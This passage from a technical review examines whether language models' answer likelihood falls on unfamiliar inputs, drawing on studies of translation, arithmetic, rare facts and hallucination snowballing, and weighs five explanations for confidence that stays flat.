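The AUROC is below 0.5 in six of the nine rows, so the model tended to be more confident on the new text than on familiar text. Even for the Koran, which has the highest AUROC, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag only about 14% of sentences.

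The model's low perplexity on legal text was justified, because it translated legal text better than sentences from its own training distribution. Legal text was also more familiar to the model than its label suggests, since it shared a larger fraction of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. The model's confidence on IT and subtitles is harder to defend. It was more confident there than on familiar sentences, but its translations were clearly worse.

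These sets don't fall into a clear order from near to far, partly because single sentences differ less from each other than whole documents do. But a score based on representations of the input separated each of the IT and subtitle sets from the reference sentences with an AUROC above 0.95. PEGASUS had been pretrained on other text before it was trained on the BBC articles, whereas the translation model was trained only on WMT15 data, so earlier exposure to subtitles in another corpus can't explain its confidence.

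The translation results rule out a general law that likelihood falls once inputs differ enough from the training data. At most, it falls for some tasks and some kinds of difference.

### Answers to maths problems

For question answering, the closest match to the summarisation result comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, released by Meta in 2023, and GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, to answer arithmetic problems with a number and no working. The training problems came from MultiArith, a set of 600 school arithmetic problems. In a typical one, a boy fills five bags with cans on Saturday and five more on Sunday, with four cans in each bag, and the model has to give the total number of cans.

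The near shifts were five other sets of arithmetic word problems, and the far shifts were five branches of MATH, a much harder set that includes algebra and precalculus. Wang and colleagues measured the perplexity of each model's answer, which is again length-normalised likelihood, but the answers were a few tokens long rather than a sentence.

| Test set | Shift | AUROC, Llama 2 7B | AUROC, GPT-2 XL |
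|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | near | 0.522 | 0.729 |
| SVAMP | near | 0.551 | 0.708 |
| SingleOp | near | 0.594 | 0.704 |
| AddSub | near | 0.629 | 0.675 |
| SingleEq | near | 0.671 | 0.871 |
| **Near average** | | **0.594** | **0.737** |
| Counting and probability | far | 0.774 | 0.791 |
| Number theory | far | 0.839 | 0.724 |
| Algebra | far | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| Geometry | far | 0.887 | 0.822 |
| Precalculus | far | 0.941 | 0.862 |
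| **Far average** | | **0.856** | **0.808** |

Llama 2 fits the pattern well, since every far shift was easier to detect than every near shift. GPT-2 XL fits it poorly because its two averages are only 0.07 apart and its highest AUROC across the ten sets is on SingleEq, a near shift.

Wang and colleagues also report the share of familiar questions that would be flagged by a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the shifted ones. For Llama 2, the average was 86% under near shift and 53% under far shift. A threshold that sensitive would be close to useless under near shift and very frustrating to use under far shift. We can also use these figures to check the earlier assumption of normal distributions. That assumption predicts 90% and 56% from the average AUROCs, and its predictions for both Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL are within five percentage points of the measured values. This tests a different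 part of the curve from the 5% false-alarm rate, but it suggests that the assumption isn't wildly wrong.

The near shifts differ a lot in difficulty. A SingleOp problem takes one step, such as subtracting 26 bottle caps from 30, while the MultiArith example takes two. A model that can do MultiArith should manage SingleOp, so there is little reason to want its confidence to drop. GSM8K problems often need several steps. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 got none of the 1,318 GSM8K problems right in the researchers' test, and training on 360 simpler problems is unlikely to have helped much. Yet GSM8K has the lowest AUROC in the table, at 0.522, so the fine-tuned model was probably almost as confident in many wrong answers as in its answers to familiar problems.

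There are two reasons for caution about this experiment. First, the fine-tuning was extreme. Llama 2 trained for 10,000 steps with eight problems in each, or about 220 passes over the 360 training problems. By the same calculation, GPT-2 XL made more than 1,000 passes. Models that have practically memorised a tiny dataset may be unusually confident, and normal fine-tuning might produce a different pattern. Second, MATH is both less familiar and much harder than MultiArith. Some of the rise in perplexity could be due to difficulty, which would also raise perplexity on hard questions from a familiar source. Wang and colleagues don't separate the two, and they use the original models' low accuracy as evidence that the new sets are out-of-distribution.

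### When most answers look alike

Wang and colleagues point out that mathematical answers contain few distinct tokens. Their sample of easy arithmetic answers had 16,136 tokens, of which only 14 were distinct. Across seven types of maths problem, samples averaged 5,422 tokens with 58 distinct ones, whereas translation samples of a similar size averaged 1,959 distinct ones. They call this "pattern collapse". Very different questions can lead to the same output. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4.

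They introduce pattern collapse mainly to explain why a model's internal representation of its output is poor at detecting shift in maths. They also use it to explain why perplexity did poorly on multiple-choice questions, where the only possible answers are the letters A to D. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on one of eight high-school subjects from MMLU and tried to distinguish its questions from those in the other seven, repeating this for each subject. Perplexity could barely tell them apart, even though some pairs were as different as mathematics and psychology.

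Pattern collapse seems at best a partial explanation for this. Having only four possible answers makes outputs look alike, but a model can still spread its probability more evenly over the four when it is unsure. A simpler possibility is that a model fine-tuned on mathematics questions is no worse at psychology questions, in which case we wouldn't expect its confidence to fall. The result shows that for short answers in a fixed format, a large change of subject can leave answer likelihood almost unchanged.

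### Is there a flat stretch followed by a drop?

Sorting datasets into "near" and "far" can't show how likelihood changes with distance. Under the normal assumption, Llama 2's average AUROCs correspond to gaps of 0.33 standard deviations for near shifts and 1.51 for far shifts. If the MATH problems are about four and a half times as far from MultiArith as the other word problems are, a steady decline in likelihood, with no flat stretch, would produce these gaps.

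If likelihood declines steadily as inputs move away from the training data, near shifts leave a weak signal that averaging over many questions from the same source would reveal. With 100 questions, a gap of 0.33 standard deviations between individual scores becomes a gap of 3.3 standard errors in their mean. Averaging won't help if likelihood stays flat. The CNN/Daily Mail result can't come from a steady decline, because likelihood rose, but Newsroom and most of the arithmetic sets look more like weak signals than no signal.

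A better test is to change the same questions by degrees. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, did this with multiple-choice questions about the meanings of words, such as which of four options is a type of debris. The prompt contained ten worked examples followed by the question in one of four versions:

- Level 0 is the original question.
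- Level 1 rewords it.
- Level 2 rewords it and inserts a few stray symbols, so that "debris" might become "de@bris".
- Level 3 inserts more of them, as in "de!br$is".

This study uses the clean version of the question as its reference, rather than a fine-tuning dataset. Only one of its scores is a likelihood: the probability of the model's top answer. Because the answer is a single token, this is the likelihood of the whole answer. Some of the other scores are entropies, and the rest are meant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

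For Llama 2 7B, the rank correlation between the noise level and the uncertainty given by this score was 0.153, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62 for telling the noisiest questions from the originals, assuming equal numbers of questions at each noise level, normally distributed scores, and an equal drop in confidence from each level to the next. Under the same assumptions, an alarm with 5% false positives would catch about 11% of the noisiest questions. This performance is similar to the near-shift results for summaries and arithmetic.

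A correlation can't show whether confidence fell in equal steps, since a score that stayed flat up to level 2 and dropped at level 3 could give the same 0.153. Chung and colleagues report correlations for a related quantity, the entropy of the model's distribution over answers, for several models. The correlation was 0.213 for Llama 2 7B, 0.115 for Llama 2 13B, 0.081 for Llama 2 70B, 0.295 for Qwen2.5 7B and −0.039 for Mistral 7B. Within the Llama 2 family, the correlation with noise was weaker for larger models, but the results vary too much between families to justify a general conclusion about size.

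Larger models' scores might change less because these models can still process the garbled question correctly, in which case the scores should be stable. But stray characters may not be harmless. In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, typos in 5% of words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU by more than 15 percentage points. If the noise here lowered accuracy by a similar amount, a correlation of 0.153 would mean that the model's confidence barely reflected the drop.

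Wrong answers in the worked examples affected the same likelihood-based score about as little as a garbled question did. Chung and colleagues put wrong answers in an increasing share of the ten examples, up to all of them, and the correlation between that share and the score was 0.167.

### Rare facts

Likelihood appears to respond much more strongly in studies of rare knowledge. *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 283,455 pairs of multiple-choice questions. The two questions in a pair have the same wording, except that one names something well documented and the other something obscure. For example, they might name two different universities. Something counted as well documented if it had more than 185 relationships in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and as obscure if it had fewer than 107. Pairing the questions removes many of the differences in difficulty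 that affected earlier comparisons.

The table shows results for two open models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and prompt | Perplexity, well documented | Perplexity, obscure | Accuracy, well documented | Accuracy, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 54.3 | 81.5 | 65.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples | 21.9 | 23.8 | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no examples | 125.0 | 211.3 | 64.5% | 52.2% |
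| Gemma 2 9B, with examples | 20.3 | 22.4 | 80.1% | 68.4% |

Zong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini combine each question with its correct answer into a statement, then measured the perplexity of that statement. Perplexity was higher for obscure subjects in every open model tested. Since the questions differ only in a name, this looks like evidence against a flat likelihood, but the table doesn't show the perplexity of the models' own answers.

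A statement about an obscure university contains the university's name, which is improbable text, so the statement's perplexity would be high even if the model knew everything about the university. It would also be high if the model confidently chose a different answer, because the score doesn't depend on which answer the model chooses. A model could therefore assign the same likelihood to the answer in both halves of a pair and still produce the differences in the table.

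Another reason not to treat statement perplexity as confidence in an answer is that worked examples nearly closed the perplexity gap on obscure subjects but not the accuracy gap. Without examples, perplexity was 50% higher on obscure subjects for Llama 3 and 69% higher for Gemma 2. With examples, it was only 8% and 10% higher. The accuracy gap grew slightly for Llama 3, from 12 to 15 percentage points, and stayed at about 12 for Gemma 2.

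The study also includes GPT-4o, whose stated uncertainty without examples rose from 14.2% on well-documented subjects to 31.0% on obscure ones. The model wrote these percentages when asked how uncertain it was, so they aren't likelihoods. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, also relied mainly on stated confidence, because some of the models they tested didn't provide token probabilities. The models rated their confidence out of ten, which can't substitute for the probability of an answer. The questions would still be ideal for a test of answer likelihood, because many concern animals, foods or medicines that the researchers invented, so no model could have learned the facts in training.

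### Checking perplexity against the training data

All the studies above infer how unfamiliar a text is from its source, the noise in it or the fame of its subject. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) could check against the pretraining data directly because they used OLMo, a family of models whose developers have published the training corpus, Dolma.

Researchers made several altered versions of a set of simple true and false statements. Some had typos or extra punctuation, some were in French or Spanish, and one had its clauses rearranged to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. For each version, they calculated the average perplexity of the statements under OLMo 7B Instruct. They also counted how often the statements' six-token sequences occurred in Dolma and took the logarithm of the average count. The correlation between the two measures was −0.69, so versions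 whose sequences appeared less often in the training data tended to have higher perplexity.

This is reasonable but limited evidence that statement perplexity reflects familiarity. The correlation is based on only twelve data points, so a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about −0.2 to −0.9. Each point is also an average over an entire altered dataset, which hides the variation between individual statements that makes a single question hard to judge. Adding a typo to every statement could clearly raise the dataset's average perplexity while many of the altered statements still had lower perplexity than ordinary ones.

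The result concerns the likelihood of a text given to the model, as in *COMPARISONQA*, and is closer to question likelihood than to answer likelihood. The two can behave very differently, as they did in Arora, Huang and He's comparison of film and restaurant reviews.

Familiar wording also has little to do with truth. When Haller and colleagues negated the statements, turning true ones false and false ones true, the average perplexity did not change.

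## Why likelihood can stay flat and then fall

At least five mechanisms could keep answer likelihood high as questions become less familiar. Several could operate at once, and some explain only why likelihood stays flat, not why it later falls.

### The rarity of the question cancels out

The simplest explanation follows from the definition of answer likelihood. If p(x, y) is the probability that the model gives to the question and answer together, then

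$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(x, y) - \log p(x)$$

Suppose a common question has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a rare one has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and the model gives its preferred answer to each a probability of 0.9. The joint probability of question and answer is 10²⁰ times smaller for the rare question, but dividing it by the question's probability gives an answer likelihood of 0.9 in both cases. Answer likelihood has no separate term for how often similar questions appeared in training.

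The algebra shows only that likelihood need not fall. The model could still give its answer to the rare question a probability of 0.3, which would be ideal if that answer had a 30% chance of being right. But training corrects the model's probabilities only on the training text, so its confidence on very different questions depends on how it happens to generalise.

The missing information seems to matter. In *Beyond Confidence* (2023), Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues found that among predictions made with similar confidence, those on atypical inputs were less accurate. They also had Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot, classify film reviews, questions and news articles, and they measured how atypical each prompt was by its −log p(x). Accuracy fell and calibration got worse as prompts became more atypical. Longer prompts tend to score as more atypical on this measure, so length may account for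 some of the effect. *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (2023) uses question likelihood, with and without dividing by length, as one of two signals that a model can't answer a question.

Li and colleagues make a more general objection to detecting distribution shift from a model's uncertainty. A classifier's probabilities measure uncertainty about the label, not about whether the input came from the training distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs might confidently call an aeroplane a cat if it shares the features that separate cats from dogs, because nothing in the classifier's training required it to learn what else exists. Conversely, a photo of several objects can leave a classifier unsure which label to choose even though the photo comes from the training distribution.

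Li and colleagues tested this on text with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set a threshold on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples. The same threshold accepted more than 95% of the examples from one new dataset (SNLI) and more than 92% from another (QNLI). Random scores would have led to 95% being accepted, so BART's scores were almost useless for detecting shift. But SNLI uses the same three-way task, so much of this confidence may have been justified, as with the restaurant reviews. Li and colleagues add that developers try to build models whose predictions don't change when an input changes in harmless ways, so those predictions are poorly suited to detecting such changes.

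Estimating epistemic uncertainty separately doesn't fully answer the objection. With unlimited training data, uncertainty about the model's parameters would disappear, but inputs from other distributions would still exist.

The objection is much weaker when the goal is to detect errors, because uncertainty about the answer is then what we want to measure. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates this with image classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data. About 93% of their errors on familiar images were made with low confidence, and these errors were hard to distinguish from images from other distributions. This overlap is a problem for detecting distribution shift, but not for catching unreliable answers, since it is useful to flag both groups.

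Cancellation can't explain why likelihood falls under far shift. If the rarity of the question never enters the score, something else must cause the drop.

### Easy tokens can hide hard ones

Averaging over tokens can hide doubt about the few that matter, as in the earlier example of a person's name. The table below illustrates, with invented numbers, the effect this could have under shift. It shows a 20-token answer with 18 "format" tokens, such as grammar and stock phrases, and two "fact" tokens.

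| | Each format token | Each fact token | Per-token likelihood | Whole-answer likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.960 | 0.445 |
| Near shift | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.896 | 0.111 |
| Far shift | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.662 | 0.0003 |

Under near shift, the model's joint probability for the two fact tokens falls from 0.64 to 0.16, but the per-token likelihood falls by only 7%. The per-token likelihood drops sharply only under far shift, when the model also assigns lower probabilities to the tokens that phrase the answer.

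However, a small fall is hard to detect only if familiar answers' scores also vary. If every familiar answer scored exactly 0.960, a score of 0.896 would identify every near-shifted answer. Dividing by length doesn't hide the fall either if all the answers are equally long, because it leaves their order unchanged. With variation, though, a familiar answer with fact tokens at 0.8 and format tokens at 0.907, perhaps because of slightly unusual phrasing, would also score 0.896.

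Real answers mix tokens that are very easy to predict with tokens that are hard to predict. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of each next-token distribution, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.693 when two tokens split it evenly. In written-out reasoning, about half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the tokens contributing most to average entropy were mainly transition words, so the hard tokens aren't necessarily the facts. This suggests that much of the variation in likelihood comes from choices about how to continue the text.

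If averaging were the main problem, looking at the single most uncertain token should help a lot. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, using ten models and eight question sets. Even after they removed any difference in average entropy, the distribution of token entropies differed between right and wrong answers in all 80 combinations, so the average does discard some information. But a score that combined the average with the maximum was barely better at detecting errors than perplexity alone. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.627 on DROP and fell from 0.727 to 0.719 on TriviaQA, and the changes on the other six sets were no larger.

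This is evidence against dilution as a major cause of missed errors, at least in short answers, but it isn't decisive. The most uncertain token may be a transition word rather than part of a fact, and Villani and colleagues didn't compare familiar questions with shifted ones.

### Default answers

When a model doesn't know the answer to a question, it may fall back on a reply that it learned to give in such cases. In 2024, Kang and colleagues proposed that this reply comes from the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. The model can't connect those questions to anything it learned in pretraining, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers tend to go with them. The best it can do without using the question is a "blind guess":

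$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training target for example i and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is the negative log-probability of the target answer, and the distribution that minimises it matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B separately on two versions of multiple-choice data from MMLU. In the first version, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second, only the familiar questions had this even spread, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As questions became more unfamiliar, the first model's probabilities approached 0.25 for each letter, and the second model's approached 0.5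 each for B and C.

The same effect appeared with trivia questions. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained with the same proportion of "I don't know" labels, but not specifically on unfamiliar questions, and its replies didn't vary with how familiar the test questions were.

The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards rather than from target answers. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so guessing at random among four options scores an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

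These results suggest that likelihood could move in either direction as questions become less familiar. The probability of the top option would fall towards 0.25 for the first MMLU model but only towards 0.5 for the second. A model trained to say "I don't know" might give that reply a probability close to 1. The default explanation therefore doesn't always predict a flat stretch followed by a drop. Its prediction depends on how varied the answers to the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples were.

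Ren and colleagues' summariser summarised some CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". This may be an example of a confident default, presumably picked up from the model's BBC training data. A stock sentence like this can have a high likelihood because each word makes the next easy to predict. Such defaults could help explain the model's higher confidence on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but most of its summaries there may have been ordinary, so it isn't clear how much the defaults contributed.

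Applying Kang and colleagues' account to the summariser also goes beyond what their experiments tested. They studied questions in a familiar style that required knowledge the model lacked, whereas a CNN article contains everything the model needs in a slightly different style. The extension is plausible because earlier work they cite found that networks without pretraining also drift towards a predictable output on unusual inputs.

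Later work suggests that unfamiliar fine-tuning examples also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers used only known facts.

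Kaplan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on unknown facts causes damage mainly through interference between similar items. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, for example, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. If the damage came mainly from teaching the model to answer whether or not it knows, any set of unknown facts should cause a similar amount. But new facts about random identifiers instead of names caused almost none, even with a million of them.

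This means that fine-tuning can cause errors on questions that would count as familiar by either definition. These errors don't refute the blind-guess account, which is about questions that the model could never answer, but the account also doesn't predict what likelihood the model should assign to these wrong answers.

### A wrong start and a confident continuation

Each probability in the product depends on the tokens the model has already written. Suppose the model wrongly attributes *Middlemarch* to Charles Dickens, giving "Charles" a probability of 0.3. "Dickens" is then almost certain, and a sentence about his childhood may be easy to predict too. If 19 further tokens have a probability of 0.98 each, the answer has a per-token likelihood of 0.924. The later tokens are likely only because of the mistake, so their high probabilities are not evidence that Dickens wrote the book.

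*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that an early mistake can lead a model to make claims it would otherwise reject. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

The probabilities show a similar pattern. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used answers in which annotators had marked the exact unsupported words. For each of four models, they tested how well uncertainty at a token separated unsupported tokens from the rest. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of an unsupported passage and only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. Since the typical passage was six to eight tokens long, uncertainty barely distinguished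 most of the tokens in an error from supported tokens.

The first token of a name or number is often the hardest to predict, even when it's right. Snel and Oh compared unsupported tokens with supported ones at various positions in the answer, not specifically with the first tokens of correct names and numbers. The 0.8 figure may therefore overstate how well a spike in uncertainty distinguishes a mistake from the start of a correct name or number.

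*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked token probabilities in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. Entropy rose sharply at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token, but the gap between the model's probabilities and those of a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. The model therefore became confident again while its probabilities still differed from the stronger model's.

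Unsupported claims also tended to follow one another. For the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims in a run of unsupported claims than on the first.

These errors may cluster partly because some parts of an answer cover more obscure material. Chakrabarti therefore intervened between consecutive claims, reducing the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. This prevented 21–60% of the follow-on errors, which is better evidence than the clustering that the earlier errors helped cause the later ones. However, the intervention also adds information from a stronger model, which might have prevented some errors even if earlier ones hadn't caused them.

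There is good evidence that models often continue confidently after a mistake. This helps explain why a long wrong answer can have a high per-token likelihood, but it doesn't by itself predict that likelihood will fall on questions far from the training data. For likelihood to fall, the input would have to be strange enough to make the model uncertain at many tokens, not just at the start of one error.

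### Predictable data can be more likely than familiar data

The last explanation comes from models that estimate the probability density of a whole input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that such a model can give higher densities to unfamiliar data than to data like its training data. They trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photos. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

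| Training images | Shifted images | Familiar test images (bits) | Shifted test images (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, house numbers | 3.464 | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST, clothing | MNIST, handwritten digits | 2.958 | 1.833 |

In both cases, the model gave much higher likelihoods to images of a kind it wasn't trained on. The same happened with two other types of image model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models didn't help.

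The reason has to do with location and spread. Suppose a model is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and we use it to score data with mean m and variance v. The average log-density is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{v + (m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Data are less likely under a model when they are farther from its mean or more spread out. Likelihood therefore falls as v + (m − μ)² rises, where v and m are the variance and mean of the data and μ is the model's mean. If the training data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the model fits them perfectly, this sum is 1. For shifted data with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, it is only 0.5, so the shifted data are more likely than the training data. If their mean moves to 2, the sum becomes 4.25 and they are much less likely. Likelihood can therefore be high under near shift and low under far shift even when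 the model fits the training data perfectly.

Nalisnick and colleagues used a more general version of this argument. The average pixel values of the two image collections were close, but SVHN had lower variance in all three colour channels, so it fell within the range of CIFAR-10. Their derivation covers a restricted form of Glow, which showed the same effect. The explanation also fits their other results. Greying images, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. A model trained on SVHN also did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN.

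Li and colleagues point out that even a perfect density model isn't the best detector of shift. In their example, the familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and the shifted data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true familiar density ranks points by their distance from 0, so a familiar point at −2 and a shifted point at 2 get the same score. This ranking has an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left would rank points from left to right and reach 0.921, even though it fits the familiar data badly. Finding the best ranking also requires knowing what the shifted data look like.

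Text has no pixel variance, but a similar formula holds. If a model p scores texts drawn from a distribution q, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log p(y)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here H(q) is the entropy of the texts, which is low when they are inherently predictable. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from q, and is zero when they match. Formulaic text, including formulaic questions, can therefore be more likely than the training text if its low entropy outweighs the mismatch.

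The image result doesn't apply in the same way to answers that the model writes itself. If we sample answers from the model, q is the model's own distribution, so the second term is zero and only the entropy remains. An unfamiliar question can then change the average likelihood only by making the model's answers more or less varied. The image result is therefore a reason for caution when scoring inputs, but it doesn't directly explain why a model is confident in its summaries or translations. At most, it suggests looking at how predictable the outputs are. For example, Ren and colleagues' translation model may have been unusually confident on subtitles and IT text because translations of these texts are more formulaic.

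Differences in location and spread can also mislead other scores for text. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) measured how far inputs were from a reference set, using features computed from a small language model. With ordinary tweets as the reference, hateful tweets had a more distant centre but were more tightly clustered, and the score tended to rank them as closer to the reference than ordinary tweets (AUROC 0.444). Artificially giving both groups the same spread raised the AUROC to 0.545. The reversal also appeared with toxic chats and ironic tweets, but ten earlier comparisons produced no further clear cases. Because the study used a distance score rather than a likelihood, it shows only that the same geometry can occur in text.

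### Telling the explanations apart

The five explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Question rarity cancels out | Reword questions strangely without making them harder for the model | Question likelihood falls but answer likelihood doesn't |
| Easy tokens hide hard ones | Score only the tokens that state the fact | Near shift becomes much easier to detect |
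| Default answers | Change the target answers of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples | Likelihood on unfamiliar questions moves towards a different level |
| Wrong start, confident continuation | Force the model to begin with a wrong answer it would rarely choose | The later tokens still have high probabilities |
| Predictable data | Compare equally distant texts that differ in entropy | The more predictable texts are more likely |

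Chung and colleagues' results came from single-token answers, which have no easy tokens to dilute the score and no continuation after a wrong start. Likelihood still barely changed with noise in the question. Dilution and confident continuation can't explain that result, though they may matter in longer answers.

Wang and colleagues' arithmetic answers were only a few tokens long, which leaves little room for either mechanism. A default answer doesn't fit well either, because a blind guess would be spread over many possible numbers and should have a low likelihood, yet Llama 2 was almost as confident on GSM8K as on familiar problems. Perhaps it applied a familiar procedure to problems that needed a different one. Cancellation would then explain why the unfamiliar question didn't lower the score, but not why the model was so confident in the wrong procedure.

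The summariser is harder to diagnose because its outputs are full sentences, so any of the first four mechanisms could be involved. A good first step would be to remove every summary that says "All images are copyrighted" and recompute the average perplexity. If the model were still more confident on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC ones, that default summary couldn't fully explain the difference.

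## Whether likelihood still separates right from wrong answers

If sequence likelihood does not fall on unfamiliar questions, that is a fault only if the model gets more of those questions wrong. Otherwise, a warning triggered by unfamiliarity would flag good answers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) raises this objection to using shift detectors to monitor classifiers.

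Even where accuracy falls, a flat average leaves open whether likelihood still ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a model gets a share a of the questions right, and its right and wrong answers have average scores r and w, its overall average score is

$$\bar{s} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

The table applies this to invented numbers.

| Questions | Accuracy | Average score, right answers | Average score, wrong answers | Overall average |
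|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Shifted, scores behave as before | 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Shifted, wrong answers score higher | 50% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Shifted, all answers score higher | 50% | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

If the model scores right and wrong answers as it did before, the average score drops because more answers are wrong. An average that stays at 0.84 therefore means that the scoring has changed. If only the wrong answers score higher, the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 0.30 to 0.12, and the ranking probably gets worse. If all answers score higher by the same amount, the ranking among the shifted questions could be as good as before. The model is badly overconfident in both cases. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the overall average, so they have to grade the answers and measure the ranking directly.

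### Comparing questions and comparing answers to one question

In 2026, Zenn and Geiping studied whether more likely answers are more often right. They used models with up to 8 billion parameters from three open families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3), including both base models, which have had only pretraining, and post-trained models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. The six benchmarks covered maths (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), exam subjects (MMLU), medicine (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and following formatting instructions (IFEval), with at most 500 prompts from each. They measured likelihood as the log-probability of the whole response, including any written-out reasoning.

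They also compared eight decoding methods, rules for producing an answer from the model's probabilities. Four work one token at a time. Low-temperature sampling, for example, exaggerates the differences between token probabilities, so likely tokens come up even more often. The other four look for answers that are likely as a whole. The simplest is best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the likeliest.

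This design let them ask whether likelihood goes with correctness at four levels.

| What varies | What Zenn and Geiping found |
|---|---|
| The question, with the model, benchmark and decoding method fixed | Likelier answers were usually right more often |
| The answer, over 32 samples for one question | Correlations averaged about zero, except on MATH500 |
| One setting of a decoding method | Making answers likelier lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it |
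| The decoding method | Methods that gave likelier answers were not consistently more accurate |

Someone who asks a question and gets one answer needs to know whether that answer is more trustworthy than the model's answers to other questions. Likelihood did fairly well at this comparison between questions, especially in post-trained models, whose correlations were mostly positive. The main exception was IFEval, where base models' likelier answers tended to be wrong more often. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models may have seen little instruction-following text in training. If so, likelihood failed on an unfamiliar task, but they didn't test this explanation.

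Zenn and Geiping sorted answers by log-probability into ten groups of equal size, then correlated the groups' average log-probabilities with their accuracy. For one model on MATH500, the correlation was nearly perfect. This method can make the relationship look stronger than it is because averaging hides the variation between individual answers, as in Haller and colleagues' study of perplexity. Suppose accuracy rises by one percentage point from each group to the next, from 45.5% to 54.5%, and the groups' average log-probabilities are evenly spaced. The correlation is then 1, but the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is only about 0.53. When Zenn and Geiping computed rank correlations on individual answers instead, they found the same pattern across benchmarks, but with less extreme values.

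Length is probably not the main reason for the result. It correlates with both likelihood and accuracy in maths, but using the average log-probability per token barely changed the rank correlations.

A better explanation for the contrast between the first two levels is that likelihood mostly tracks how hard a question is for the model. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Answers to the easy questions all have a likelihood of 0.8, and 90% are right. Answers to the hard questions all have a likelihood of 0.3, and 30% are right. Likelihood is then useless for choosing between two answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.5, but its AUROC over all the answers is 0.81.

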